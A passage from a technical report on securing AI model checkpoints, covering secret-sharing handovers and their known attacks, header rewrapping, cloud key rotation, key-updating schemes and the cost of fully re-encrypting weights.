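A dishonest keyholder can use a handover to destroy the key. Wong and colleagues found that the verifiable secret sharing described earlier, which Desmedt and Jajodia suggested adding, is not enough to prevent this. Its commitments prove that all the pieces from one keyholder lie on one polynomial, but not that the polynomial's constant term is the share the keyholder holds.

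Suppose keyholder 2 deals 36 + 7x instead of 35 + 7x and publishes matching commitments to 36 and 7. Every piece passes its check, and the new keyholders' shares are consistent with each other. But they are shares of 2 × 89 − 36 = 41 (mod 101) instead of the key, 42, which can't be recovered once the old keyholders have erased their shares.

Wong and colleagues were designing an archive for records such as medical files and classified documents, held on servers that come and go over the years, which is close to an AI developer's problem. They close the gap with a public fingerprint of the key, g raised to the power of the key, which every keyholder stores and passes on. The new keyholders check that the fingerprints of the old shares combine into the fingerprint of the key. With the earlier toy values, g = 64 and p = 607, the fingerprints of 89, 35 and 42 are 376, 7 and 339. In fingerprints,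 2 × 89 = 35 + 42 becomes:

376² = 552 and 7 × 339 = 552 (mod 607)

The false share 36 has the fingerprint 448, and 448 × 339 is 122, so the check fails. In a 3-of-5 handover, each new keyholder performs about nine exponentiations for both kinds of check, which is a negligible amount of computation.

In this protocol, the new keyholders learn the key's fingerprint from the old keyholders. If two of the three old keyholders taking part report the same false fingerprint, the new keyholders can see that the reports differ but cannot tell who is lying, and a majority vote would pick the false fingerprint. They have to start again with a different set of three old keyholders. Wong and colleagues' formula for the worst case gives 9 restarts for a 3-of-5 split and 92,377 for a 10-of-19 split.

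A developer with five keyholders could tolerate nine restarts, but can avoid them by keeping a signed list of the fingerprints of all current shares where the old keyholders cannot alter it. A false share then immediately reveals who dealt it. Sharma and Srivastava's PIVOT, the 2026 design whose four-stage switch the previous section described, has a resharing protocol that similarly requires each old server to prove that the value it deals comes from the share to which it is already committed. The new group then signs a certificate for its own commitments, which could serve as the trusted starting point for the next handover.

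### Protocols for groups that keep changing

Schultz (2007), in the MIT master's thesis *Mobile Proactive Secret Sharing*, argues that fixed groups are unrealistic even if no person ever leaves, because a machine needs new private keys after a break-in and is then in effect a new member. Schultz therefore treats the start of every epoch as a handover to a group that may or may not overlap with the old one. The threshold can also change, so a developer might raise it when researchers find a serious Windows vulnerability and lower it again after installing the patch.

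The thesis also drops Wong and colleagues' assumption that all the new keyholders are honest, which Schultz considers unrealistic. Its protocol tolerates an attacker who controls up to t keyholders in the old group and another t in the new one. Like most protocols without deadlines, it needs 3t + 1 keyholders. One keyholder acts as coordinator and proposes which dealings to use. This reduces traffic as long as the coordinator is honest.

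Schultz describes an attack to which former keyholders are particularly exposed, in which the attacker cuts a keyholder off from the network and tricks it into revealing its secrets without breaking into it. For example, keyholder 1 might miss a handover and still hold its old share, 89. An attacker who has since obtained other members' old signing keys could send it properly signed instructions to hand that share to a "new group" made up of the attacker's own machines. The defence is forward-secure signatures. Each signing key is valid for only one epoch and its owner erases it afterwards, so someone who steals keys later cannot sign for an earlier epoch.

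Early protocols of this kind used a lot of bandwidth. Schultz quotes measurements of the protocol by Zhou and colleagues and objects that a real system would need to tolerate at least six corrupted servers. The next large saving came from *CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), a protocol designed for blockchains. If no keyholder fails, its direct traffic grows only with the square of the group's size. *Decentralize Your Secrets with CHURP* (Hacking Distributed, 2019) compares it with Schultz's protocol for a group of 100.

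| Protocol | Keyholders | Traffic for one change of shares |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 4 | 47 kB |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7 | 3.4 MB |
| Zhou and colleagues | 10 | 220 MB |
| Schultz | 100 | 5 GB |
| Maram and colleagues, no failures | 100 | 2 MB |

If the growth rates hold for small groups, Schultz's protocol would need roughly 120 kB for seven keyholders and CHURP about 5 kB for five. Both amounts are negligible for a company that writes petabytes of checkpoints a day. A better basis for choosing a protocol is how it behaves when several keyholders are down or cheating, but few designers have measured this for their own protocols.

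CHURP changes thresholds by using two-variable polynomials with a different degree in each variable, so that one sharing of the key has two thresholds. It also has a slower mode for when keyholders cheat. The fast mode depends on a one-time trusted setup, and CHURP switches to the slower mode if a check shows that someone has compromised that setup. Oasis, a blockchain network, has proposed CHURP for the nodes that manage its keys. Under the proposal, an administrator gives each node a unique nonzero number, because a node numbered zero would receive the key itself as its share.

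The drand network has used resharing in practice for years. Its members are independent organisations that jointly publish random numbers by signing with a split key. When members join or leave, the old group reshares the signing key to the new group, which takes over at an agreed time. The public key stays the same, so users can keep verifying the numbers without updating anything. Resharing a developer's wrapping key likewise leaves that key unchanged, so every header remains valid, including those on disks in a vault that nobody has opened for years.

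### What former keyholders can still do

Keeping the same key also has a disadvantage, which is that any k shares from one epoch rebuild it forever. Suppose that keyholder 1 secretly kept 89 at the handover, leaves a year later and gets in touch with keyholder 3, who kept 82. The weights for points 1 and 3 are 3/2 and −1/2:

(3 × 89 − 82) ÷ 2 = 84 ÷ 2 = 42 (mod 101)

Former keyholders who kept enough shares from the same epoch can combine them to rebuild the wrapping key, even if they left at different times. No later refresh or handover can prevent this. In a 3-of-5 split, any three of the original keyholders who kept their first shares can still rebuild the key after ten years and fifty refreshes. Resharing on every departure therefore protects against former keyholders only if enough keyholders erase their old shares each time, while they are still trusted employees with no obvious reason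 to keep them.

A former keyholder may not need another keyholder's help. If the keyholders open headers by sending three shares to one machine, anyone who controlled that machine could have copied the whole key, as could whoever created and split it.

A flawed refresh protocol can let a former keyholder keep an old share up to date. *On Proactive Verifiable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Nikov, Nikova and Preneel, 2007) describes such an attack, which D'Arco and Stinson found in a published scheme. In that scheme, each keyholder broadcast part of a random polynomial to prove that the polynomial was zero at zero. Because the polynomials were symmetric in two variables, the broadcast also revealed how much the crucial part of every share would change. A former keyholder who listened could add that change to the old share and get the current one. D'Arco and Stinson proposed repairs. Nikov and colleagues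 then tried two resharing protocols of their own and found that a similar attack broke both. All these schemes are designed to keep the secret safe against unlimited computing power, and the attack does not apply to the Feldman-based refresh described earlier.

One defense against collusion is to keep each share inside hardware that never releases it, such as an HSM. A keyholder who resigns then leaves the share behind, as long as the company keeps the device. Erasure is also more credible because the device's program does it, not the user. But the device has to do the polynomial arithmetic for refreshing and resharing internally, which an ordinary HSM probably cannot do without custom code. Any backup of the device is also another copy of the share. And anyone authorized to log in can still use the share without exporting it, so a keyholder could have opened headers before leaving and kept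 the decrypted contents.

Keyholders can also use the key jointly without ever assembling it. Kudelski Security's *Audit of ING's Threshold ECDSA Library* (2021) describes how this works for signing keys. Each keyholder computes a partial signature, and a leader can combine these into one signature but cannot reuse them for another.

The same idea works for wrapping keys if the developer uses a public-key method such as ElGamal instead of AES for the header. An ElGamal header contains a number c, and opening it requires c raised to the power of the key. Keyholders 1 and 2, with their new shares 55 and 68, send c⁵⁵ and c⁶⁸ to the machine that needs the checkpoint. That machine squares the first number and divides by the second, which gives c⁴² because 2 × 55 − 68 = 42. It can use c⁴² to open this header but no other, because it never receives the key itself, 42.

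Desmedt and Jajodia adapted their resharing to joint use of this kind and found that RSA, another public-key method, is best avoided because its shares grow longer at each handover. This happens because the keyholders must not know the number at which their arithmetic should wrap around, so they have to work with ordinary integers. ElGamal shares stay the same size, which suits a key that may change hands dozens of times. However, a large quantum computer would break ElGamal, and a thief can copy a header today and wait for one. Joint use also protects only the wrapping key. Anyone who copied the data key while a machine was decrypting the checkpoint keeps access until the developer re-encrypts the file with a new key.

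The remaining reply is to replace the wrapping key itself after a departure, which makes all retained shares useless for headers written from then on. HashiCorp Vault, a widely used program for storing passwords and keys, offers this under a name that is easy to misread. Vault encrypts its stored data under an encryption key, encrypts that under a root key, and protects the root key with an "unseal" key, which it splits 3-of-5 by default. Two commands change different parts of this chain:

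- *Rekey* asks a quorum of the current keyholders for their shares, then creates a new unseal key and splits it afresh. The administrator can choose a new number of shares and a new threshold at the same time.
- *Rotate* adds a new encryption key for data that Vault writes from then on, and keeps the old ones so that earlier data stays readable. It requires no shares and changes none.

Vault's *rekey* operation makes a departed keyholder's share useless, but *rotate* does not. Rekeying is not resharing in Desmedt and Jajodia's sense, because the Vault server collects the shares and rebuilds the old key in its own memory, so the keyholders have to trust that server.

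Replacing the key looks more attractive for checkpoints than for most other uses of split keys. Resharing protocols are often designed for cryptocurrency wallets, where a new key means moving all the money to a new address, and for drand it would mean updating every user. A developer only has to rewrite a 60-byte header for each checkpoint. However, the developer must find every header, and an old copy of a header still opens with the old key. Resharing has neither problem as long as fewer than k shares from any one epoch have survived. It makes sense to reshare at every departure and to replace the key as well whenever that condition is in doubt.

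### Handovers that fail halfway

A handover, like a refresh, can stop halfway and leave too few shares of either the old or the new set to rebuild the key. *Attacking Threshold Wallets* (Aumasson and Shlomovits, 2021) describes an attack called "Forget & Forgive" that causes this in a software library for cryptocurrency wallets. In that library, a new keyholder that received an invalid piece aborted and kept its old share, while one that received only valid pieces overwrote its old share with the new one.

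In the modulo-101 handover, a malicious keyholder 2 could send a false piece to keyholder 1 and a valid one to keyholder 4. Keyholder 1 then aborts and keeps its old share, 89, while keyholder 4 saves its new share, 94. Combining these gives 20 instead of the key, so the two honest keyholders can no longer recover it. Keyholder 2 can demand a ransom because it still has its old share, 35, which works with keyholder 1's, and its new share, 68, which works with keyholder 4's. Without keyholder 2, the key could be recovered only if the departed keyholder 3 had failed to erase its share, 82.

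Aumasson and Shlomovits point out that a single dishonest participant could do this, and in some cases so could an outsider able to corrupt selected messages. The library's maintainers responded by adding a final round in which every member of the new group sends an acknowledgement to both groups, and nobody saves anything to disk until all the acknowledgements have arrived. The drawback is that any single participant can stop a handover by staying silent.

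A few months later, Kudelski Security found that the fix could make things worse. It works only if everyone receives the same acknowledgement, and many programs "broadcast" by sending each recipient a separate message. Suppose A, B, C and D share a key with a threshold of three and want to add E. At the end of the handover, E sends an acknowledgement to A and B and a refusal to C and D. A and B switch to their new shares and discard the old ones, while C and D keep their old shares and discard the new ones. Neither pair has enough shares to meet the threshold, and A and B can use the key only with E's help. Kudelski Security found no fault in ING's code or in the protocol's security proof, which assumes a reliable broadcast that each application has to provide.

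All five keyholders belong to the same company, so the developer can fairly easily give them a shared log that everyone reads and nobody can edit. Posting acknowledgements there prevents a keyholder from telling different people different things. The log contains no shares, so it does not need to be secret.

Keyholders who are offline during a refresh cause a related problem. In *Refresh When You Wake Up*, Kondi, Magri and colleagues (2019) studied refreshes in which only as many devices take part as the threshold requires, and the others catch up later. All honest devices, including those that were offline, must agree on whether the refresh succeeded, because otherwise some erase old shares that the others still need. The paper calls this requirement unanimous erasure. For keys with a threshold of two, they found an efficient protocol that uses a public ledger to reach this agreement. It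 added 14% and 24% to the computing time of two existing signature protocols, and less than 200 bytes of traffic. For general thresholds, they proved that unanimous erasure is impossible under these conditions, even with a ledger, and they illustrate the argument with a 3-of-4 split.

In a 3-of-5 split, it is risky for three keyholders to carry out a handover while the other two are on holiday if as many as two of the three might be dishonest. It is safer to wait until everyone is online, or to treat a keyholder who cannot be reached as having left.

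Crashes are more common than sabotage. Silence Laboratories, which sells software for split keys, guards against crashes much as PIVOT does. Its software stores the new share in a separate slot and keeps using the old one until both sides have confirmed the change. The departed keyholder's share also works until then, so the developer should limit how long confirmation can take.

A dishonest participant can also raise the threshold without anyone noticing. *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes the attack. In the modulo-101 handover, keyholder 2 deals 35 + 7x + 5x² instead of 35 + 7x and publishes honest commitments to all three coefficients. The pieces match the commitments and the polynomial starts at the correct share, so both checks described earlier can pass. But the new shares are now 50, 48 and 14, which lie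 on a curve instead of a line. Keyholders 1 and 2 get 2 × 50 − 48 = 52 instead of the key, 42. Recovering the key now takes all three keyholders, so the 2-of-3 split has become 3-of-3. If keyholder 2 had also added an x³ term, recovery would take four shares, and only three exist.

The remedy is to count each dealer's commitments and reject any dealer who publishes more or fewer than the threshold requires. Wong and colleagues' formula uses a fixed number of commitments, so a program that follows it exactly would reject the oversized polynomial, but a program that loops over every commitment it receives would not. Trail of Bits found ten codebases that omitted this check when first generating a key. It found no resharing program with the flaw, but warned that most published resharing schemes based on Feldman's method allow the attack if the programmer forgets the check. The attack can do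 more harm during resharing because the key may already protect something valuable.

Trail of Bits wrote to the maintainers in January 2024. Seven acknowledged the report, and four of them had fixed the problem or planned to. An eighth replied after a reminder. Two had not replied by publication. One of them, Trust Machines, merged the missing check in October 2024, according to *Common Multi-Party Computation Pitfalls*, an online catalogue of such bugs.

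A developer can also catch this by having the new keyholders try to open a test header that protects nothing before anyone erases an old share. They should test in groups of exactly k. In a 3-of-5 split, a test with all five keyholders would succeed even if the threshold had risen to five. Two tests with three keyholders each are enough to include everyone at least once.

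## What does changing the wrapping key achieve when the file stays as it is?

Refreshing and resharing both keep the same wrapping key, so neither helps once a thief has rebuilt that key. The developer then has to rewrap, which means encrypting the same data keys under a new wrapping key without changing the files. Rewrapping takes little enough computation to do for a whole archive at once, but a data key that leaked earlier can still decrypt its file.

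### Replacing a header

For one checkpoint, rewrapping takes four steps:

1. A machine fetches the 60-byte header from storage.
2. It decrypts the header with the old wrapping key and gets the data key. If the header's tag does not match, someone has altered the header and the machine stops.
3. It encrypts the data key under the new wrapping key, with a fresh nonce.
4. It writes the result to storage in place of the old header.

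The encrypted file never moves, so it can stay on tape or in a slow archive.

The fourth step is the risky one, because overwriting the only good header with a faulty one makes 14 TB unreadable. A cautious developer keeps the old header until a machine has opened the new one and used the data key to decrypt part of the file. The developer can then erase the old header, and can erase the old wrapping key once no other header depends on it.

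An HSM that holds both wrapping keys can do the second and third steps internally, so the data key is not exposed to any other machine. This is harder with a split wrapping key. In the running example, three keyholders have to cooperate to open the old headers. If they rebuild the wrapping key on one machine, that key and then each checkpoint's data key will be in that machine's memory. An attacker there could copy all the data keys, which total only 32 kB for a thousand checkpoints. This is a reason to rewrap only when necessary if the wrapping key is split.

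The ElGamal headers described earlier reduce this exposure. The keyholders can open them without assembling the old key, and the machine needs only the public half of the new key to write new ones. However, the machine still has access to the data keys.

### Why a 14 TB file has to be in chunks

A file of this size may have one header or many, depending on how the software divides it. AES-GCM requires some division because its counter limits each encryption to about 64 GiB.

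In GCM, AES encrypts a series of input blocks, each made of the 12-byte nonce and a 4-byte counter, rather than the file itself. Each result is 16 bytes of random-looking "keystream", which the software combines with 16 bytes of the file by XOR (1 where two bits differ, 0 where they match). A 4-byte counter has 2³² values, which limits the keystream to 2³² × 16 bytes, or 64 GiB. GCM reserves two of those values, so the exact limit is 32 bytes lower.

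Past that point, the counter would start again and the keystream would repeat. An attacker could then XOR two stretches of the file encrypted with the same keystream, which would cancel the keystream and leave the XOR of two stretches of weights. Anyone who knew one stretch could work out the other. The 14 TB checkpoint therefore needs at least 204 chunks (the segments mentioned earlier), or 30 for the 2 TB of weights, each with its own nonce.

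The chunks can share a data key, since a different nonce already gives a different keystream. But training software usually saves a large checkpoint as many files, and a storage service may give each file its own data key. Designers also often choose much smaller chunks, because a machine should not use any part of a chunk before it has checked the tag for the whole chunk. Rewrapping remains cheap in every case:

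| How the developer encrypts the 14 TB | Data keys | Headers read, and the same amount written |
|---|---|---|
| One data key for the whole checkpoint | 1 | 60 bytes |
| One per 64 GiB chunk | 204 | 12 kB |
| One per 64 MiB chunk | 208,617 | 12.5 MB |

Even 12.5 MB is less than a millionth of the checkpoint.

### Two cloud services called rotation

Cloud providers use the word "rotation" for a service that leaves existing headers unchanged. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, stores customers' wrapping keys in its Key Management Service (KMS). AWS's guide *Rotate Amazon KMS keys* explains that rotating a KMS key creates new secret material, by default once a year, which KMS uses for everything it encrypts from then on. KMS keeps all the old material and uses the matching version to open older headers. The guide warns that rotation does not change data keys and "will not mitigate the effect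 of a compromised data key".

AWS recommends against rotating KMS keys unless regulations or contracts require it, because KMS keeps the old key material and rotation therefore adds no security benefit. One common reason to change keys is that a key used on too many messages can begin to leak information, but a wrapping key encrypts only short data keys and almost never reaches that point. Rotation also doesn't withdraw access. The KMS key remains the same logical key with the same permissions, so an employee who was allowed to use it can still open headers from before and after the change.

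Google Cloud also keeps old versions of a key, but its services differ in how they treat existing data keys. Google Cloud's *CMEK key rotation* describes three patterns. Some services, such as the database Firestore, automatically rewrap existing data keys under the new version. Others, such as BigQuery, use the new version only for new data, and a third group keeps using the original version for everything. Files already in Cloud Storage, where a developer would probably keep checkpoints, stay on their original key version. Destroying that version after a rotation would make those checkpoints unreadable.

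If someone may have misused a key, Google Cloud's *Re-encrypting data* advises customers to decrypt the data with the old version, encrypt it again with the new one, and then disable the old version or schedule its destruction. When the data is itself a data key, this is rewrapping. Disabling the old version matters as much as creating the new one, because until then anyone who can use the key can still unwrap the data key from a stolen copy of an old header.

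Amazon's storage service, S3, can now rewrap a stored file ("object") under a different KMS key without moving its data. AWS announced the operation, *UpdateObjectEncryption*, on 29 January 2026 in *Change the server-side encryption type of Amazon S3 objects*. According to AWS's *Updating server-side encryption for existing data*, S3 re-encrypts only the data key, typically within milliseconds whatever the size of the object. Objects in the slowest archive tiers do not have to be restored first. Each call costs the same as an ordinary write request. For large archives, AWS's *Update object encryption* describes batch jobs that can cover up to 20 billion objects.

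The older method was to read each object and write it again under the new key, which means 28 TB of traffic for the example checkpoint. The new operation has limits that matter for an archive of checkpoints:

- It doesn't support objects encrypted with keys that the customer supplies with each request, or with S3's dual-layer encryption. A developer that supplies its own keys so that AWS does not store them therefore cannot use it.
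- It fails on objects under Object Lock, a feature that stops anyone from deleting or overwriting an object for a set period. An administrator can lift some locks first, but not those in "compliance mode". The same lock that protects a checkpoint from sabotage ties it to its old wrapping key.
- If S3 keeps several versions of an object, a request changes only the current one unless it names another.
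- It does not carry over to replicas in other buckets (S3's storage containers), which need requests of their own.

To retire a KMS key completely, the developer would create a new key, move every object and version to it, and only then disable the old one. AWS's *Rotate keys manually* warns users to keep the original key enabled for data it encrypted.

All this applies to keys that the cloud provider uses on the developer's behalf. A developer that encrypts checkpoints before uploading them, as in the running example, has its own headers and must rewrap them itself. It should store each header as a separate small object, because cloud storage services generally do not let customers edit part of an object. Changing 60 bytes at the start of a large file could therefore require rewriting the whole file.

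### What an unchanged data key gives away

In *Key Rotation for Authenticated Encryption* (2017), Everspaugh, Paterson and colleagues analysed the rewrapping method that Amazon and Google used. The researchers knew of nobody who had defined what security it was supposed to provide.

Everspaugh and colleagues model an attack as a game in which the attacker has stolen some of several wrapping keys. The attacker chooses two messages, receives one of them encrypted under a key that is still secret, and has to tell which message it is. The attacker can also request rotations from one key to another. If a rotation would move this encrypted file to a stolen key, the attacker receives the new header but not the new file. They include the header because an attacker who took over the key owner's machine would receive headers during a rotation.

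An attacker with a stolen wrapping key can always break ordinary rewrapping with two requests. The first returns the encrypted file. The second returns a header for the same file under the stolen key, which the attacker opens to get the data key. That data key also decrypts the first copy of the file, because rewrapping leaves the data key unchanged. Everspaugh and colleagues could prove the method secure only when the attacker has no stolen keys, although the procedure is meant to deal with stolen keys.

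A stolen wrapping key does not by itself expose every file in the system, because the attacker also needs each file's header under that key. But an attacker could obtain both for a checkpoint. Suppose a thief copies the encrypted file from an archive in the first year, without any key, and the developer rewraps its header in the third. If the thief breaks into the key server in the fourth year and steals the new wrapping key and the new header, they can open the first-year copy without going back to the archive.

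The paper's second attack is on integrity. Someone who has learned the data key can encrypt a different file under it and replace the original with that file. The header still opens and the tags are valid, even if the developer has since moved the header to a wrapping key that nobody has stolen. The developer could then load modified weights, and decryption would not reveal the change.

### KSS, a cheap repair

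Everspaugh and colleagues propose a modified method called KSS that prevents both attacks. The software draws a random value y as long as the data key, stores y next to the encrypted file, and puts the XOR of y and the data key in the header in place of the data key itself. Recovering the data key requires both y and the XOR.

Each time the header moves to a new wrapping key, the key owner also draws a fresh random value and XORs it into both parts. With 4-bit toy values, a data key of 1101 and a fresh value of 0011:

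| | Part in the header | Part next to the file | XOR of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1011 | 0110 | 1101 |
| After | 1000 | 0101 | 1101 |
| New header, old file copy | 1000 | 0110 | 1110 (wrong) |

This is effectively a 2-of-2 split of the data key with a share refresh at every rewrap. The thief in the earlier example would have the new header but the old value stored next to the file, so combining them would give the wrong key. As with any refresh, the protection depends on the storage host really replacing its old value and on the thief not learning the new one.

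KSS also puts an encrypted hash of the original file in the header to stop someone from swapping the file. A hash is a short fingerprint that should be infeasible to reproduce with a different file. After decryption, the software recomputes the hash and rejects the file if the two hashes differ. Someone who knows only the data key cannot change the hash in the header, because that requires the wrapping key. The ordinary AES-GCM tag would not prevent this swap, because anyone with the data key can construct a different file with the same tag.

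With a 32-byte hash, the header would grow from 60 to about 120 bytes, and the host would store another 32 bytes next to the file. Everspaugh and colleagues prove that KSS protects confidentiality and integrity no matter how many other wrapping keys the attacker has stolen. The main extra work for an AI developer is hashing 14 TB when encrypting the checkpoint and again when loading it. Many processors can share that work if the hash is designed for parallel use.

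KSS never changes the data key. An attacker who controls the key server and the storage host at the same time, even briefly, can XOR the two parts to get the data key and copy it. That copy will still decrypt the file after the developer removes the intruder, replaces every wrapping key and refreshes both parts.

### Taking the key now and the file later

Everspaugh and colleagues argue that an intruder's ability to decrypt the file later adds to the harm of a break-in, even if the intruder had access to both systems and could have read the file at the time. The intruder has to get out only the data key, which is much smaller than the file, and can decide later how much to decrypt.

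A 4 kB customer file is only 125 times the size of its key, while the 2 TB of weights in the example are 62.5 billion times the size of theirs. The argument is therefore much stronger for AI models than for most data that companies encrypt. The table gives the time needed to send each item over a fully used connection.

| What the thief sends out | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| 14 TB training checkpoint | 31 hours | 130 days |
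| 2 TB of weights | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| 0.5 TB, at 4 bits per weight | 67 minutes | 4.6 days |
| 32-byte data key | 0.26 microseconds | 26 microseconds |

A thief who can read the decrypted weights may need less time than this if they compress the weights first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that heavy compression can shorten such a transfer from months to days.

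Giving each of the 204 chunks its own data key would hardly slow the thief down, because the keys would total about 6.5 kB and take 5 milliseconds to send at the slower speed.

AI developers have begun to use the size of their models as a defence against theft, but this does not stop an attacker from stealing a data key. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used. In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit the rate at which data leaves the systems that hold its weights and can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic expected the limits eventually to become low enough that getting the weights out undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems.

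Anthropic has since reported, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default and that fewer accounts have standing access to systems that hold weights. According to a blog summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's risk report lists bandwidth limits among ten controls. The public version redacts caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot tell how complete the limits are.

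In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues go further. They want hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if nobody detects the theft, and want organisations to set it according to the size of the model. For 2 TB to take a full year, the cap would have to be about 0.5 Mbit/s. A data key would pass through at that speed in half a millisecond and would not look like unusual traffic. The draft assumes that the protected models are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and calls for other controls where the protected asset is not much larger, as is always the case with a key.

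The thief still needs the encrypted file, and how hard it is to get depends on where the developer stores copies. If every encrypted copy is behind the same cap, stealing the key does not avoid the 18.5 days. But people tend to store encrypted files less carefully than plain ones, partly because encryption is meant to allow this. A copy may be with a cloud storage provider or on a disk in transit, where no such cap applies. A thief with the data key can then take the file months later from a place the developer didn't consider dangerous.

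A developer that relies on bandwidth limits should therefore apply them to encrypted checkpoints as well, or keep data keys where software cannot copy them. The key store inside the accelerator that Thiergart and colleagues propose would protect the data keys of models in use this way. After a break-in that may have exposed data keys, only re-encrypting the file under a new data key protects it, and this does not protect copies the thief already has. ReCrypt, another scheme by Everspaugh and colleagues, also changes the data key but requires far more computation.

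### When rewrapping is enough

Rewrapping can still protect checkpoints from a thief who has stolen only the wrapping key, because the thief also needs a header and the encrypted file to read one. If the developer rewraps every header and erases the old ones before the thief reaches them, the stolen key can't be used to decrypt any checkpoint. Rewrapping is quick enough for the developer to finish first, since a thousand checkpoints of 14 TB have only 60 kB of headers in total. For a full re-encryption, just reading the files once would take 16 days at 10 GB per second. The developer does have to find every old header, including those in backups.

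Rewrapping also withdraws access from people and programs that were allowed to use the old wrapping key, including former keyholders who kept their shares, unless they kept any data keys.

Whether changing only the wrapping key is enough depends on who has seen the data keys, which logs can help establish. If an HSM unwraps every header and logs each request, the developer can check which machines received the data key for a given checkpoint. If the log is trustworthy and none of those machines was compromised, there is little reason to re-encrypt the file. If the three keyholders instead rebuild the wrapping key on an ordinary server, no log can rule out that someone copied the key and used it elsewhere to open other headers.

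Rewrapping can also replace an ageing algorithm. A large quantum computer would break ElGamal headers but would leave AES-256 with about 128 bits of security, which is still infeasible to break. A developer could therefore move the headers to a quantum-resistant method without re-encrypting the 14 TB of data. *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (Bin Junaid, 2026) uses this combination for business files, with AES-256-GCM for the file and the post-quantum standard ML-KEM to protect its key. An ML-KEM header would be about 1.6 kB instead of 60 bytes. The change needs to happen early because it can't protect ElGamal headers that a thief has already copied.

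## What does it take to put the whole file under a new data key?

Once a thief has copied the data key, only full re-encryption helps. The developer generates a new data key, encrypts the whole checkpoint under it and erases the old file. On the developer's own machines, this mostly means moving data. If the file is on a host that must not read the weights, re-encryption becomes a cryptographic problem.

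### Re-encrypting on the developer's own machines

For one checkpoint, the plain method has five steps:

1. A trusted machine draws a new data key and writes a new header for it. If the thief may also have the wrapping key, the developer has to replace that key first.
2. The machine reads a chunk of the old file, checks its tag and decrypts it in memory.
3. It encrypts the chunk under the new data key and writes it to a new file, so the plain weights never reach a disk.
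4. After the last chunk, it reads the new file back, decrypts it and compares a hash of the weights with one that the developer recorded when training ended.
5. It switches to the new file and header, then erases the old file, the old header and the old data key.

The hash in the fourth step should come from somewhere the thief could not reach. Anyone who has the old data key can swap in modified weights with valid tags. A machine that checked only the tags would accept the modified file and re-encrypt it under the new key, which would make the tampering harder to find.

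The encryption itself is quick. *Improving Speed and Security in Updatable Encryption Schemes* (Boneh, Eskandarian and colleagues, 2020) reports a peak AES speed of 4.45 GB/s on one core of a desktop processor. At that speed, one pass over 14 TB takes 52 minutes. The steps above need three passes (decrypting, encrypting and decrypting again to check), which take 2.6 hours on one core. The chunks are independent, so 100 cores could do the work in about a minute and a half if the storage were fast enough.

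Storage is therefore the limit, and the MLPerf Storage benchmark provides current speeds. According to OpenSFS (2026), the systems in the benchmark range from 2 to 700 GiB per second (1 GiB is 7% more than 1 GB). In the round published in September 2026, NVIDIA (2026) tested its AIStore software on three, six and twelve storage machines, and the speed grew almost in proportion to their number. StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* reports an even higher speed for an Everpure system with 30 data nodes. The table shows how long each system would take to read the old file, write the new one and read it back, with the three steps done in sequence.

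| Storage | Read, GiB/s | Write, GiB/s | One 14 TB checkpoint | 1,000 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest in the benchmark | 2 | 2 | 5.4 hours | 226 days |
| AIStore, 3 machines | 34.2 | 33.6 | 19 minutes | 13 days |
| AIStore, 12 machines | 136.5 | 133.3 | 4.8 minutes | 3.3 days |
| Everpure, 30 data nodes | 833.0 | 877.5 | 46 seconds | 13 hours |

OpenSFS lists the benchmark's trillion-parameter checkpoint at 18 TB, more than the 15 TB given earlier. At that size, all the times in the table would be 29% longer.

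A company that trains models of this size already needs fast storage. MLCommons calculates that a cluster of 100,000 accelerators should finish writing a checkpoint in 4.4 seconds, which requires 3.2 TB/s for a 14 TB checkpoint. Re-encrypting a thousand checkpoints moves about as much data as that cluster writes in a few days, and takes roughly 2,600 core-hours of AES. Neither the data transfer nor the computation is a real obstacle for a developer whose checkpoints are on storage like this, although the transfer would compete with training for bandwidth.

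Old checkpoints are more likely to be on slower, cheaper storage. A file on tape has to be copied back to disk before it can be re-encrypted, and the times in the last column of the table grow to months if the archive can supply only a few gigabytes per second. The developer can start with the checkpoints whose data keys are most likely to have leaked, which shortens the wait for those files.

The new file also needs free space, because erasing the old one before checking the new one could destroy the model. Re-encrypting one checkpoint at a time takes 14 TB, while re-encrypting all thousand in parallel would take 14 PB. Replacing a file chunk by chunk takes only about 69 GB, even with the largest chunks that GCM allows. Until the last chunk is replaced, the file is partly under the old key and partly under the new one, so the software must record which key each chunk uses and be able to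 resume after a crash.

The machine that re-encrypts the file holds the old data key, the new data key and the plain weights, which is a greater concern than the time or space the work takes. An attacker who controls the machine during the re-encryption gets the very access the developer was trying to take away. The developer should therefore use a freshly installed machine that few people can log in to, rather than whichever server is idle.

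### When the file is on someone else's machines

Suppose the 14 TB file is stored with a cloud provider that should not be able to read it. The developer could download the file, re-encrypt it and upload it again. Over a fully used 10 Gbit/s connection, each direction takes 3.1 hours for one checkpoint and 130 days for a thousand. Providers also charge for outgoing data. At the $0.11 per gigabyte given in *Akeso* (Gloudemans, Niroula and colleagues, 2025), the download costs about $1,500 for one checkpoint and $1.5 million for a thousand. If the developer limits how fast data can leave its network, as described earlier, the upload is slower.

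Renting a machine from the same provider avoids the slow connection and the fee, and a trusted execution environment can hide the weights from the provider while the machine re-encrypts them. Gloudemans and colleagues tried this with 1 GB of small files. Downloading and re-encrypting each file took 132 seconds on an ordinary virtual machine and 135 or 136 seconds on two types that encrypt their memory. Earlier studies they cite found up to 30% more latency. For most developers, this looks like the simplest way to re-encrypt on a host they don't trust, if they trust the processor's maker and accept the risk of side channels (leaks through timing, power use and the like).

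Updatable encryption lets the host re-encrypt the file under a new key without seeing the unencrypted weights. The developer sends the host an update token, a short value computed from the old and new keys, which the host uses to convert the encrypted file. The token's length must not depend on the file's length, since otherwise sending the token could be no better than uploading the file again.

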